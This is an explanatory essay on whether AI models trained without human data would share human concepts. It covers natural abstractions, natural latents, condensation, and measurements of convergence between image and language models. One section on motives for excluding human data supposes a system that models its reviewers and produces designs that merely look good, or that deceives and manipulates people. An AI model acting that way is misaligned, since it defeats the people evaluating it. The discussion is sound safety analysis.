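# Would AI models trained without human data share human concepts?

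## What training without human data means, and why shared concepts matter

Most well-known AI models learn from things people made. A large language model, which is the kind of model behind a chatbot, learns by predicting the next word in a huge amount of human writing. Other models learn from scientific instrument readings, computer simulations, photographs without captions, or games they play against themselves. Such a model can become very good at predicting its part of the world without being given any human description of it. It is an open question whether the model also sorts the world the way people do, and the answer matters to anyone who hopes to understand the model or give it instructions.

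A language model learns the human category "tree" from text such as field guides, timber contracts, poems, and gardeners' arguments about whether a banana plant counts. A second model might be trained only to predict the next readings from instruments in a forest, such as laser scans of the canopy, soil moisture and sap flow, recorded hourly for years. It might arrive at the same category without being told that a forest is made up of trees, because the readings around one trunk rise and fall together, and a model that groups them will predict better. Or it might settle on other units. A stand of aspen can be a single organism with thousands of trunks on one root system, and tracking the root system may be a better way to predict where the water goes.

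If the second model has a concept close to "tree", a forester can ask it which trees will die in a drought and look inside the network for what the answer depends on. If it has no such concept, the forester gets accurate forecasts of sensor readings and has to work out from them which trees will die.

A *concept* here is any reusable distinction or variable that a mind or model uses to sort, predict or act. A mind or model's *ontology* is the whole set of concepts it uses to describe the world. A system's *world model* is the part that represents its environment and predicts what will happen there.

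### How much of the training comes from people

*Human data* means anything in training that people wrote, labelled, chose, photographed or did. It comes in degrees.

| Training material | What people put into it |
|---|---|
| Text and captions | The concepts themselves, by name, and the connections people draw between them |
| Labels ("oak", "not oak") | A list of categories, and a decision about where each one ends |
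| Photographs without labels | The choice of what to photograph, and how to frame it |
| Simulations and instrument readings | The choice of what to simulate or measure, and in which variables |
| Self-play, where a system improves by playing a game against itself | The game: its pieces, its legal moves and what counts as winning |

The data in the middle row carries more human influence than it may seem to. People point cameras at faces, dogs and dinners, and they put what they care about near the centre of the frame. Even without labels, millions of such pictures give a model a strong hint about what counts as an object. Instrument readings also reflect human concepts. A weather station records temperature because physicists already had the concept and built thermometers to measure it. The order of the rows is only rough, because a simulation whose variables a chemist picked by hand may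 contain more of chemistry's concepts than any photograph does.

Programs like AlphaZero, from the AI company DeepMind, use the least human data. AlphaZero taught itself chess, shogi and Go from only the rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). But people invented all three games and kept them because they found them worth playing.

No existing system is completely free of human influence. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar, then a researcher at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute observed that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who designed them. So "human-free model" is shorthand for a model with little or no human data in its training, and each case needs its own account of how much human influence remains.

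### Two hypotheses and a worry

The hopeful view among AI safety researchers is called the natural abstraction hypothesis. Its main proponent, John Wentworth, stated it in two parts in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system can be described with far fewer numbers than the system itself. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but an engineer needs little more than its temperature, pressure and volume to predict what it will do to the machine around it. Wentworth identifies such summaries with the concepts people ordinarily use. The second part is that a wide variety of learners, including humans, will come to use approximately the same summaries.

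Some of these parts could be true and others false. Perhaps the world has good summaries that every capable learner finds, while people, with their particular senses and needs, have found only some of them. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), a long critique of Wentworth's programme, also distinguishes the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from any particular mathematical account of what an abstraction is. Someone can accept the claim and still doubt any such account, including the later theorem about "natural latents".

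The platonic representation hypothesis comes from machine learning and concerns *representations*, the patterns of numbers inside a network that stand for given inputs. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that as networks improve, they are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, even when their training data and tasks differ. They argue that a photograph of a tree and a sentence about it are partial records of the same world, so a network that models either kind of record well enough must recover some of what lies behind both. They also expect convergence because fewer representations work for a thousand tasks than for ten, so adding tasks narrows the options, and because larger networks are more likely to be able to learn the best representation. But they note that models with different sensors may never converge completely,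 since touch, for example, conveys an object's shape but not its colour.

Their main claim is about networks agreeing with one another. Such agreement wouldn't show that the networks share human concepts, since two networks could agree perfectly on a description of the forest that no forester would recognise. Much of the evidence also comes from models trained on large amounts of human data, in the form of photographs and text.

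Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, holds roughly the opposite view. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, reads him as basically rejecting natural abstraction and expecting AI systems to have ontologies "fundamentally alien" to ours, at least in the places that matter. In support, Wentworth quotes Yudkowsky's statement that "the AI doesn't have thoughts built up from the same concepts you use". Yudkowsky's example there is GPT-3, a language model trained entirely on text, so his worry isn't limited to models trained without human data, though one would expect it to be most serious for them.

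Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth's post is more graded than the summary. He expects some overlap in concepts used purely to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects the match to be worse for concepts about what one can do with things, and worst for *reflective* concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that holds them. His example is "easy to understand". Easiness isn't a feature of the environment, and a system with nothing like effort may have no such category, or may have several that group things differently from ours. He puts human values among the reflective concepts. He also thinks more of his disagreement with Wentworth is about whether current training methods can make an AI pursue any intended goal, even one it has a concept for.

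Wentworth, who gives the strong version perhaps a 10 to 20 percent chance of being true, describes the problem it would create as one of translation. If a faithful translation of "human" into the system's internal language were too long to fit in the system, an instruction to protect humans would attach to whatever nearby category the system does have. That category might differ from ours in just the unusual circumstances where the instruction matters. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks, would yield loose correlations that break down in new situations. This case, where one system's concepts have no short, faithful translation into another's, is called *ontology mismatch*.

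People who expect alien concepts disagree about where they will appear. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts little drift in concepts like dogs and tables, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people already use. It predicts a lot of drift in theoretical physics and mathematics, because human concepts in those fields have kept changing. Physicists have replaced the ancient Greek account of matter, for example, while the concept of a dog has barely changed. This prediction is close to the reverse of Yudkowsky's guess about electrons. One can at least partly check the disagreement by training a model on physical data and looking for the variables physicists use.

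### Why anyone would leave human data out

One motive for training without human data is safety. Kumar and Garrabrant asked their readers to imagine an AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. The engineers try it on made-up cities first, and the designs look good. If the system contains a detailed model of what people approve of, a design may look good because it is good or because it suits the reviewers, and the reviewers can't tell which from their own approval. If the system never modelled people, looking good is better evidence of being good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare the first case to a student who prepares from past exam papers. As the student's mark rises, it becomes a less reliable measure of what the student knows.

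They had two other reasons. A system with a good psychological model of people can deceive or manipulate them much more easily. Bugs are also less frightening in a system with no human preferences to get wrong. A flipped sign in an objective about human welfare could lead to about the worst possible outcome, while the same bug in an objective about puzzles would waste electricity.

The same paper acknowledges that human influence is hard to avoid. Transit systems are for people, so it is hard even to state the task of designing one without describing people. Engineers who reject each flawed design and try again are still selecting, if more weakly, for designs that get past engineers. Close oversight can also introduce human data, since developers may train the system on their own verdicts about its reasoning.

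This motive requires a model that shares some human concepts and lacks others. A safe and useful forest model would share the forester's concept of a tree but have no concept of what foresters like to hear. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers an extreme version, a system whose ontology contains only fundamental physics, so that it could not easily model human psychology. But the essay warns that a system reasoning in exotic physics would be very hard to interpret. Avoiding human data therefore helps only if the model still learns harmless concepts, such as that of a tree.

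The other motive is capability, because a model that imitates people might be limited to what people know. David Silver, who led the research behind AlphaZero, left DeepMind and launched a London company called Ineffable Intelligence on this premise. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion, Europe's largest seed round (a start-up's first big investment) (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). The company uses reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. According to a press release from its computing supplier, Google Cloud (2026), it aims to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge and skills "without relying on human data", and expects this system to "rediscover and then transcend" inventions such as language, science and mathematics. As of June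 2026 the company had no product. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has also cofounded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn from their own experience "rather than from us" (Sequoia Capital, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*).

Even this plan involves some human input. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an investor's announcement, promises an agent that learns "in a world built to teach it", without pre-training or imitation. Somebody still has to build that world and decide what earns a reward. The word "rediscover" also presupposes that a learner starting from nothing would arrive at mathematics and science that people could recognise, which is roughly the natural abstraction hypothesis. "Transcend" adds the assumption that the learner would then go beyond what people know.

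### Three questions, and the tools for asking them

"Does the model share our concepts?" runs together three questions that can have different answers.

1. Is a given human concept present in the model?
2. Does the model use it?
3. What does the model have that people lack?

The forest model might represent tree height accurately, because height is easy to compute from a laser scan, while its forecasts depend on something else. The answer to the first question would then be yes, and the answer to the second no. Or the model might use every concept in the forester's handbook, along with many others that aren't in it.

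The standard tool for the first question is the *linear probe*. Suppose the forest model represents each plot of ground as a list of 500 numbers. An ecologist visits 1,000 plots and notes which ones contain a dead standing tree. The probe is a simple formula that multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts a dead tree if the total passes a threshold. A computer finds the weights that work best on 800 of the plots, and the ecologist then tests the formula on the other 200. If it is right for 95 percent of those, when always guessing "no dead tree" would be right for 60 percent, then the representation contains information about dead trees in an easily readable form.

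The probe has to do better than guessing, though, and also better than the same formula applied to the raw sensor readings. If the formula does equally well on the raw readings, the model's training added nothing. A probe also finds only the concepts that somebody thought to look for, and finding a concept doesn't show that the model uses it. To test that, a researcher has to shift a plot's 500 numbers in the direction that the probe associates with dead trees and see whether the model's forecast of sap flow drops.

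*Representational similarity* measures how far two systems agree about which inputs are alike, without using named concepts. Huh and colleagues use a version based on nearest neighbours. For example, two models are given the same 101 pictures, and for each picture we list the two others that each model represents most similarly. If one model puts the oak closest to the beech and the maple, and the other puts it closest to the beech and a lamp post, they share one of two neighbours, so the oak scores 0.5. The similarity score is the average over all the pictures. Complete agreement gives 1, and pure chance would give about 0.02 here. A person can replace one of the models by judging which pictures are alike. Because a single number summarises all the inputs, two systems can score well and still differ on the one distinction somebody cares about.

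The third question needs a method that doesn't start from a list of human concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each representation as a sum of a few features from a long list. For the forest model, it might have 5,000 features available but use only 20 for any one plot. Its training rewards it for rebuilding the original 500 numbers accurately and penalises it for using many features at once. Nobody names the features in advance, so the ecologist interprets each one afterwards by looking at the plots where it is active. One feature might pick out standing water, another recent storm damage, and a third plots with nothing obvious in common. That third feature might mark a real regularity that ecologists have missed. It might also be an accident of how the autoencoder divided up the representations, since a second run from a different random start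 often produces a somewhat different list.

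## When two predictors of the same world must share a concept

Two models can make the same predictions and work quite differently inside. In 1975, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine raised the problem that two scientific theories can agree on everything anyone could observe and still describe the world in different terms. A forester and a forest model could make the same prediction for every sensor reading over the next ten years without sharing any concept like "tree".

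In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two idealised learners, Alice and Bob, who predict the same observations. They prove a theorem about when Alice can be certain that her concept is recoverable from Bob's internal variables, whatever those variables are. This theorem is so far the most rigorous support for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

The observations come in two parts, X₁ and X₂, and Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of the two. Each also uses a *latent variable*, which is inferred rather than observed, to explain why the two parts are related. Alice's is *A* and Bob's is *B*. These assumptions alone don't require *A* and *B* to be alike.

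### Mediation and redundancy

The standard example is a closed box of gas that has settled to an even temperature. Let X₁ be the position and velocity of every molecule in a thimbleful at the left end, and X₂ the same for a thimbleful at the right end. To someone who doesn't know how hot the gas is, the two are related, since fast molecules on the left make fast molecules on the right more likely. To someone who knows the temperature, the molecules on the left give no further clue about those on the right. The temperature therefore *mediates* between the two ends. In symbols, with Λ for the temperature:

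P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

An observer could also work out the temperature from either thimbleful alone. This is *redundancy*, and it means that there are functions f₁ and f₂ for which

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A *natural latent* is a variable that meets both conditions. Either condition is easy to meet without the other. For example, a complete record of every molecule mediates, because it leaves nothing more to learn. A constant such as the number 7 is redundant, because anyone can give its value whichever small sample of gas they examine. A variable that meets both conditions has to contain everything the two ends share and nothing else.

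*The Plan − 2025 Update* (Wentworth, 2025) explains why a gas should have such a variable. Each collision between molecules magnifies any uncertainty about their velocities. After a short time, the only facts that still help predict the gas are those that collisions leave unchanged: its total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. This is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because it depends on the gas.

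### Why Bob's variable determines Alice's

If Alice's latent *A* is redundant and Bob's latent *B* mediates, then *B* determines *A*, which means anyone who knows the value of *B* could in principle work out the value of *A*.

To prove this, suppose *B* did not determine *A*. Then for some value of *B*, Alice's variable *A* would be "hot" with a probability p strictly between 0 and 1, and "cold" otherwise. Because *A* is redundant, Alice can read it from either the left end or the right end, and the two readings always match. But because *B* mediates, the two ends are independent once its value is known. The chance of reading "hot" on the left and "cold" on the right would then be p × (1 − p), which is more than zero, so the readings would sometimes differ. This is a contradiction, so *B* must determine *A*. The same argument works when *A* has more than two values.

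It follows that being a natural latent is sufficient for translation. If Alice's concept is a natural latent, it is redundant, so any mediating variable Bob uses will determine it. Bob's variable doesn't have to be a natural latent. If it is, Alice's variable also determines Bob's, and the two carry exactly the same information, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

Being a natural latent is also necessary for Alice's guarantee to hold. Bob may use any mediator, including X₁ itself, since someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. If the guarantee is to cover that choice, *A* must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so *A* must be a function of X₂ as well, which gives the redundancy condition.

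The version of Bob who uses X₁ also shows how weak the guarantee is. He has no concept of temperature, only a long list of molecules from which somebody could calculate it. In the forest example, this would be a model that only stores its sensor readings. A probe could find tree height in that model's internal state, but no better than it could in the raw data. The theorem would still hold even if Bob encrypted his list with a fixed key. Wentworth describes ontology mismatch as the lack of a *short* translation, but the theorem doesn't limit the translation's length.

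Wentworth and Lorell argue that real learners will end up with something closer to temperature itself, though they offer this as intuition and haven't proved it. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains at least as much information. A predictor that has to pass what it knows through a narrow channel should therefore tend to keep the natural latent and drop the rest. The natural latent is also the largest redundant variable, so tracking it helps a system that has to cope with losing any one of its inputs.

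### When the conditions hold only roughly

To be useful, the theorem has to allow for imperfect redundancy, because two thimblefuls of gas never give exactly the same temperature. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error as *conditional entropy*, written H(*A* | X₁), which is the average uncertainty about *A*, in bits, that remains after seeing X₁. An unseen fair coin flip has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a variable that X₁ fully determines has 0.

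Let r be the largest number of bits of *A* that either part leaves open. Let m be the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share once *B* is known. Then

H(*A* | *B*) ≤ m + 2r

Their worked example is a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and flips it another 1,000 times. Someone who sees only the second batch can nearly always tell which side she noted. The exceptions are coins very close to fair, which bring the average uncertainty to 0.058 bits. The coin's bias mediates exactly between the batches, so m is 0. The theorem therefore guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the side Carol noted.

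The guarantee is much less useful when each part is small and noisy. Suppose two neighbouring plots of forest each have one moisture sensor, which reads "wet" half the time and "dry" half the time, and the two sensors agree on 90 percent of days. Alice uses the first sensor's reading as her latent, and Bob uses the second's. They make identical predictions, and both latents mediate. But on one day in ten, Alice's "wet" is Bob's "dry". Knowing Bob's value leaves

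−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

of Alice's value open, out of the 1 bit she started with. So there is no guaranteed translation between them.

Choosing a better latent wouldn't solve Alice and Bob's problem. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* analyses the same pair of bits with results from the 1970s. The two readings share 0.53 bits of information, but the amount both observers could extract with certainty is zero, because every combination of readings sometimes occurs. The simplest variable that explains all the agreement carries 0.87 bits. In the forest, it would be a hidden weather bit that each sensor gets wrong about 5 percent of the time. An exact natural latent exists only when those three quantities are equal, and even a little noise makes them differ. If one bit is a perfect copy of another, both observers can extract the whole bit. But if a coin flip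 replaces the copy just 1 percent of the time, they can extract nothing with certainty, even though the two bits still share 0.955 bits of information.

In a noisy world, then, exact natural latents hardly exist, but the approximation gets much better when the parts are larger. Suppose each plot has eleven sensors, and each sensor independently gets the weather wrong 5 percent of the time. A majority vote in either plot would be wrong on fewer than one day in 100,000, so Alice and Bob could rely on different plots and still mean the same thing by "wet". Wentworth and Lorell make the same point with a loaded die. A single roll reveals little about the loading, but the first 500 rolls and the next 500 give nearly the same estimate of it.

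Some mismatch remains even with large parts. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* describes Alice and Bob watching one room through cameras in opposite corners. If the two feeds follow a joint bell curve, any variable that explains all of their agreement includes something that neither feed can determine alone. This remainder approaches half a bit as the feeds become more alike, and disappears only when they are identical. The essay concludes that an AI's version of a shared concept will always hold a remainder relative to ours. But half a bit isn't much here. In the die example, Alice would gain that much by adding Bob's rolls to her own, which would narrow her margin of error by about 30 percent. The two could still discuss the die without trouble.

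### What a human-free model does to the assumptions

Alice and Bob are much more alike than a forester and a forest model. They have the same observations, make the same predictions and agree on how to divide the world into parts.

The first of these conditions may fail if the two predictors have different sensors. A forester looks at leaves and bark, while the model gets laser scans and sap flow. The theorem only requires their observations of X₁ and X₂ to match, so the forester could learn to read the model's instruments and both could use those readings as X₁ and X₂. The guarantee would then cover only concepts that can be determined from those readings. A participant in the online discussion of *Natural Latents* pointed out that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine. For example, sap-flow data wouldn't reveal that a grove is sacred to the people who live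 beside it.

Shared instruments also make any agreement harder to interpret, because people chose what those instruments measure. *An ontology of representations* argues that current AI systems are converging on the human-scale world "as filtered through human instruments and theories".

The second assumption is that the predictions match, but people train such models in the hope that they will predict better than a forester. Even nearly equal predictions don't guarantee nearly equal concepts. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a counterexample in which a cable carries a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the cable works, so for her the output copies the input, and her natural latent is the entire million-bit message. Bob is almost certain that it is broken, so for him the two ends are unrelated and his natural latent is empty. Each allows a chance of about 2⁻⁵⁰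 that the other is right. As a result, their predictions differ by only about 50 bits of KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are, even though their natural latents differ by a million bits.

Commenters on that essay doubted that this is a defect. A single decisive experiment can be a small amount of evidence and still change how neuroscientists divide up the brain, so perhaps concepts should be this sensitive. A partial fix also appeared a few weeks later. It is a way to construct latents that stay close when predictions are close, although the bound gets weaker as the number of parts grows. Also, a single message through the cable would settle the argument between Alice and Bob, so disagreements of this kind can survive only in situations that neither learner has seen. A forester and a model that predicted equally well over fifty ordinary years could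 have very different concepts of what happens in an unprecedented drought.

Scale affects the third assumption, that the predictors agree on how to divide the world into parts. When a sliding, insulated piston separates two cylinders of gas, it moves until the pressures are equal, but the temperatures can stay different. The natural latent across the two cylinders is therefore pressure alone, while across chunks of gas inside one cylinder it also includes temperature. If the parts are single molecules, neither quantity is a natural latent, because you can learn almost nothing about the other molecules from the speed of one.

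The aspen stand is a similar case. The leaves, bark and wood of one trunk all carry information about its health, while the many trunks all carry information about their common root system. A forester who thinks in terms of trunks and a model that tracks roots may both be using natural latents, but over different parts. The theorem would guarantee a translation between these latents only if they were defined over the same parts.

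Finally, a natural latent has to exist. Three flips of a coin with an unknown bias don't have one, even approximately, because no single flip reveals the bias. When a natural latent does exist, it determines only which information a learner needs. *The Plan − 2025 Update* lists questions that natural latents leave open, including how a mind should represent that information and what laws connect the variables. For example, a model could contain temperature, pressure and volume without containing the gas law in any form that a physicist would recognise.

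### Condensation, a rival account

A natural latent is a single variable, whereas people have concepts in layers, such as this oak, oaks, trees and plants. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* covers all the layers at once. The essay *Condensation* explains it with an information desk, where clerks answer visitors' questions from a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions together, and the clerk has to fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The only goal is to minimize the total amount of text fetched. If fluid mechanics and population dynamics both need differential equations, the clerks should put the equations in a third notebook with both tags, so that a clerk answering questions about both subjects fetches those pages only once. To keep the total small for every set of questions, the clerks have to sort what they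 know into reusable pieces.

Eisenstat proved that any two nearly perfect ways of organising the same data must approximately correspond. *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents* shows that Wentworth and Lorell's result for two natural latents is a special case, in which one variable holds what all the observations have in common and each observation has its own variable for its peculiarities. The summary also considers a more complex case, in which data points fall into four clusters and the clusters fall into two groups. The arrangement that scores well has separate variables for the centre of each cluster, the centre of each group and the shape that all the clusters share.

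The two theories have similar weak points. Perfect condensation also depends on redundancy, because any single observation must be enough to determine every shared variable above it. Some data can't be condensed well, and the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed. *Research directions in condensation* adds that the match between two arrangements may be looser than one to one. For example, if two people summarise a long random walk by recording its position at different moments, it takes a few of one person's variables to determine each of the other's. In interpreting a model, this would mean that a human concept corresponds to a small group of the model's features rather than a single one.

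### Is it the world or the learner?

The discussion above concerns concepts that help with prediction. *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when two systems share concepts, it is almost always because the systems are similar, not because of a fact about the world. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", however long it looks at the sky.

The essay's best example is a game on a board of 6 by 6 pixels, each black or white. A program moves a cursor and can flip the pixel beneath it. It scores a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. A program with plenty of memory can play perfectly using separate instructions for each of the 36 pixels. Only a program that has to be short needs the concept "top half". If the scoring instead rewards a white rim and a black central square, a short program will have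 the concepts "rim" and "centre", and no use for "top half". The concepts differ even though the board, the sensors and the memory limit are the same. According to the essay, if the hypothesis applies only to systems with similar sensors, surroundings, limits and goals, it comes close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

A defender of the hypothesis, replying below the essay, fully accepted only one of those conditions, that the surroundings be mostly the same. The defender argued that sensors can differ, but the more they differ, the more capable the learner has to be. People can't see infrared or radio waves, for instance, but came to use both concepts as their abilities grew. The defender also argued that systems with fairly general abilities should converge even if their goals and limits differ, and that a failure to do so would refute the hypothesis.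 A system could avoid natural abstractions by simulating every particle, but that could take exponentially more computation. Another commenter imagined both players on the same board, where each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict its moves.

The pixel game is consistent with the theorem about natural latents. The board starts in a random state, so no pixel carries information about any other, and there is nothing for a natural latent to summarise. The concept "top half" comes entirely from the scoring. But the game does show that a learner can need concepts that come from its goals, and the theorem gives no reason to expect other learners to share them. One commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* expects love and humour to be concepts of this general kind, natural for minds built like ours and less so for an AI.

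The defender's reply also makes the hypothesis difficult to test. The defender predicts full convergence only for systems with general abilities, and most models trained without human data do one narrow job. A network that only has to predict a planet's next position may succeed without anything like Newton's concept of force. The defender would not count that as a refutation, because narrow systems use only some of the natural abstractions. The defender does still predict that narrow systems will draw their concepts from a discrete set. Two of them might use different concepts from that set, but there shouldn't be a continuous range of concepts in between.

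The *convergent abstraction hypothesis*, a more modest position introduced in May 2026, holds that learners converge on a concept when they face similar data and similar pressures, and that the convergence may depend on some unnoticed feature of their design. Evolution provides the analogy: sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs had very different ancestors but developed similar bodies because they all had to swim fast through water. Squid hunt in the same water but look nothing like them, because squid never had a backbone. Under this hypothesis, any mind in our universe would probably arrive at arithmetic and solid objects, since the pressure to compress what it knows is so general, and natural latents are one source of convergence among several. Most of the evidence for natural abstraction fits this weaker claim equally well, because when similar systems agree, either the world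 or their similarity could be responsible.

The two hypotheses lead to different expectations about inputs designed to fool a model. An ordinary image classifier agrees with people about photographs of apples, but an attacker can find a pattern of noise, too faint for a person to notice, that makes it label an apple as a toaster. The classifier's concept of an apple matches ours much less well outside natural photographs. If a classifier instead sees each image at several resolutions and has to give consistent answers across them, the changes that fool it start to make sense to people. To make it label a cloud as a mountain, for example, the attacker has to add a dark outline and reuse the cloud's white pixels as snow. So a classifier trained on photographs could learn a human-like concept of a mountain, but whether it did depended on a detail of its design.

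The same thing could happen in the forest. Suppose an ecologist finds a variable in the model that matches "healthy tree" on every plot anyone has surveyed, then has a computer search for the planting scheme that maximises it. The search will favour whatever raises the variable, including conditions unlike those of any surveyed plot. If "healthy tree" is natural in Wentworth's sense, the resulting scheme should still be full of healthy trees. If the match depended on ordinary conditions, the computer may find a scheme that scores high without producing healthy trees.

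## Image and language models: the evidence for one shared representation

Most experiments on convergence use ordinary image and language models, because anyone can download hundreds of them. These models are trained on large amounts of human data, which makes them an easy test for shared concepts, and agreement among them may not carry over to models trained without human data.

### The original experiments

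Huh and colleagues, who proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, first studied 78 image models. They measured how many of 19 image tasks each model's representations could solve, then compared which of 1,000 photographs of places each model represented as similar. The models that solved more tasks matched one another more closely, while the weak ones varied widely.

Comparing an image model with a language model is harder because they can't take the same input. Huh and colleagues gave the image model 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave the language model their captions. They computed the same neighbour score as in the earlier oak example, but with 10 neighbours instead of two. For a picture of a lighthouse, one list holds the 10 pictures closest to it in the image model, and the other holds the 10 captions closest to its caption in the language model.

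If the two lists were unrelated, each of the 10 pictures would have a 10 in 1,023 chance of also being on the caption list. The lists would then share about 0.1 neighbours on average, for a score of about 0.01. The highest score Huh and colleagues found was 0.16, which means that even the best-matched models shared an average of only 1.6 neighbours out of 10. That is about sixteen times as many as chance would give, but the other 8.4 differed. Huh and colleagues left open whether this gap was mostly noise or a sign of major differences.

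The trend in the scores impressed people more than their size did. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Better image models likewise shared more neighbours with the language models. CLIP, an image model trained on pictures with their captions, scored highest, as one would expect if human descriptions help raise the score.

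Huh and colleagues also cite work by other researchers, who used a single linear map to connect an image model and a language model that had been trained separately. The combined system could caption pictures and answer questions about them. The researchers had to fit the map using example pairs, but a linear map is a very simple translation.

Two of the three causes that Huh and colleagues propose came up earlier: more tasks leave fewer workable representations, and larger networks are more likely to reach the best one. Neither would stop a network with billions of adjustable numbers from finding an elaborate solution that no other network shares. The third cause, meant to rule out such solutions, is that networks tend to settle on simple fits to their data, a tendency that Huh and colleagues suggest gets stronger with size. If so, some of the convergence comes from how networks learn, and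 a learner with a different inductive bias might not converge on the same representation.

They also proved that convergence happens under idealised conditions. Their learner predicts whether two observations occurred close together in time. In its best representation, the similarity of two things is, up to a constant, the logarithm of how many times more often they occur together than by chance. If lighthouses and gulls occur together four times as often as by chance, their similarity is log 4, or about 1.4. When every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description, pictures and descriptions occur together at the same rates as the events they represent, so a learner trained only on pictures and one trained only on descriptions end up with the same similarities. Real captions don't meet that condition, because they leave out most of what is in the picture and one caption fits many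 pictures.

### Correcting for chance

Neighbour lists are only one way to compare two models. *Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, uses every pair of items. For each model, a computer fills in a table of 1,024 rows by 1,024 columns with the similarity of each item to each other item, then adjusts it so that every row and column averages zero. If K and L are the two adjusted tables,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

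The result is 1 when one table is a scaled copy of the other. CKA is a *global* measure, since it also counts the similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. Huh and colleagues preferred to compare neighbours partly because exactly how similar unrelated things are may not matter.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger networks can get higher scores without agreeing more. One reason is width, the number of values in each representation. In a very wide network, unrelated items have similarities near zero, but every item is still perfectly similar to itself. The similarity tables of two such networks both have large numbers down the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, so they match even if the networks have nothing in common. Width barely affects the neighbour score, because its chance level depends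 only on the number of neighbours and the number of items.

The other reason is depth. A network processes its input in a series of layers, each with its own representation. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model give 768 comparisons. Deeper models give more comparisons, so a high score is more likely to occur by chance.

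To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that each picture was paired with a random one, then repeated the whole search through the layers. They did this many times and found the threshold that only about 5 percent of shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is

(observed score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the observed score is below the threshold. For example, a CKA of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17.

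Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of image and language models, using the same Wikipedia items. It reduced the correlation between a language model's capability and its CKA with the image models from 0.86 to 0.45. For the neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that global convergence largely disappears, though 0.45 is not negligible, and that networks are converging on which items are near each other. Even among neighbours, the distances differed between models. They present their "Aristotelian" version as a refinement of the original Platonic hypothesis.

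### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Ten neighbours out of 1,024 items is about the closest 1 percent. In a collection that small, the nearest item to a particular car may be any other car, or a lorry. Two models could then give the car the same neighbours only because the collection contains nothing more similar.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, tested this by enlarging the collection. They kept the original 1,024 items as queries but searched for neighbours among a million items, and then 15 million. For one widely used image model, DINOv2, and one language model, OpenLLaMA, the neighbour score fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which means the share of neighbours they had in common dropped from 13.5% to 0.8%. When the collection contains many cars, an image model can find one in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about another car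 of the same make, so the two models choose different but sensible neighbours.

Larger collections don't simply break the score, since pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on them. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 percent of items instead of the nearest 10, the agreement between image and language models held steady. They concluded that these models share broad categories but organise the details differently. On their account, the "local" agreement that survived calibration was less local than the term suggests.

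A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times the score expected by chance for 15 million items. Koepke and colleagues accept this, but point out that two identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a score above chance falls far short of showing convergence.

Huh and colleagues had found that more detailed captions raised the score, so Koepke and colleagues tested whether short captions were limiting finer agreement. They had another model write descriptions of up to 500 words for photographs of a thousand kinds of object. Agreement rose at first but stopped improving somewhere between 100 and 250 words. By then, the CKA between image and language models was 83 to 92 percent of that between image models. On a stricter score based on the ranking of all the distances, the figure was only 51 to 58 percent. Noise doesn't explain the remaining difference, because language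 models from different makers order the pictures within a category almost identically when given the same descriptions. Image models also agree well with one another, but their order differs from that of the language models.

The tendency for agreement to rise with capability has also weakened. Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models, including newer and stronger ones. Agreement with DINOv2 levelled off when they ranked the models by tests of reasoning and knowledge. The rise partly continued when they ranked them by tests closer to next-word prediction.

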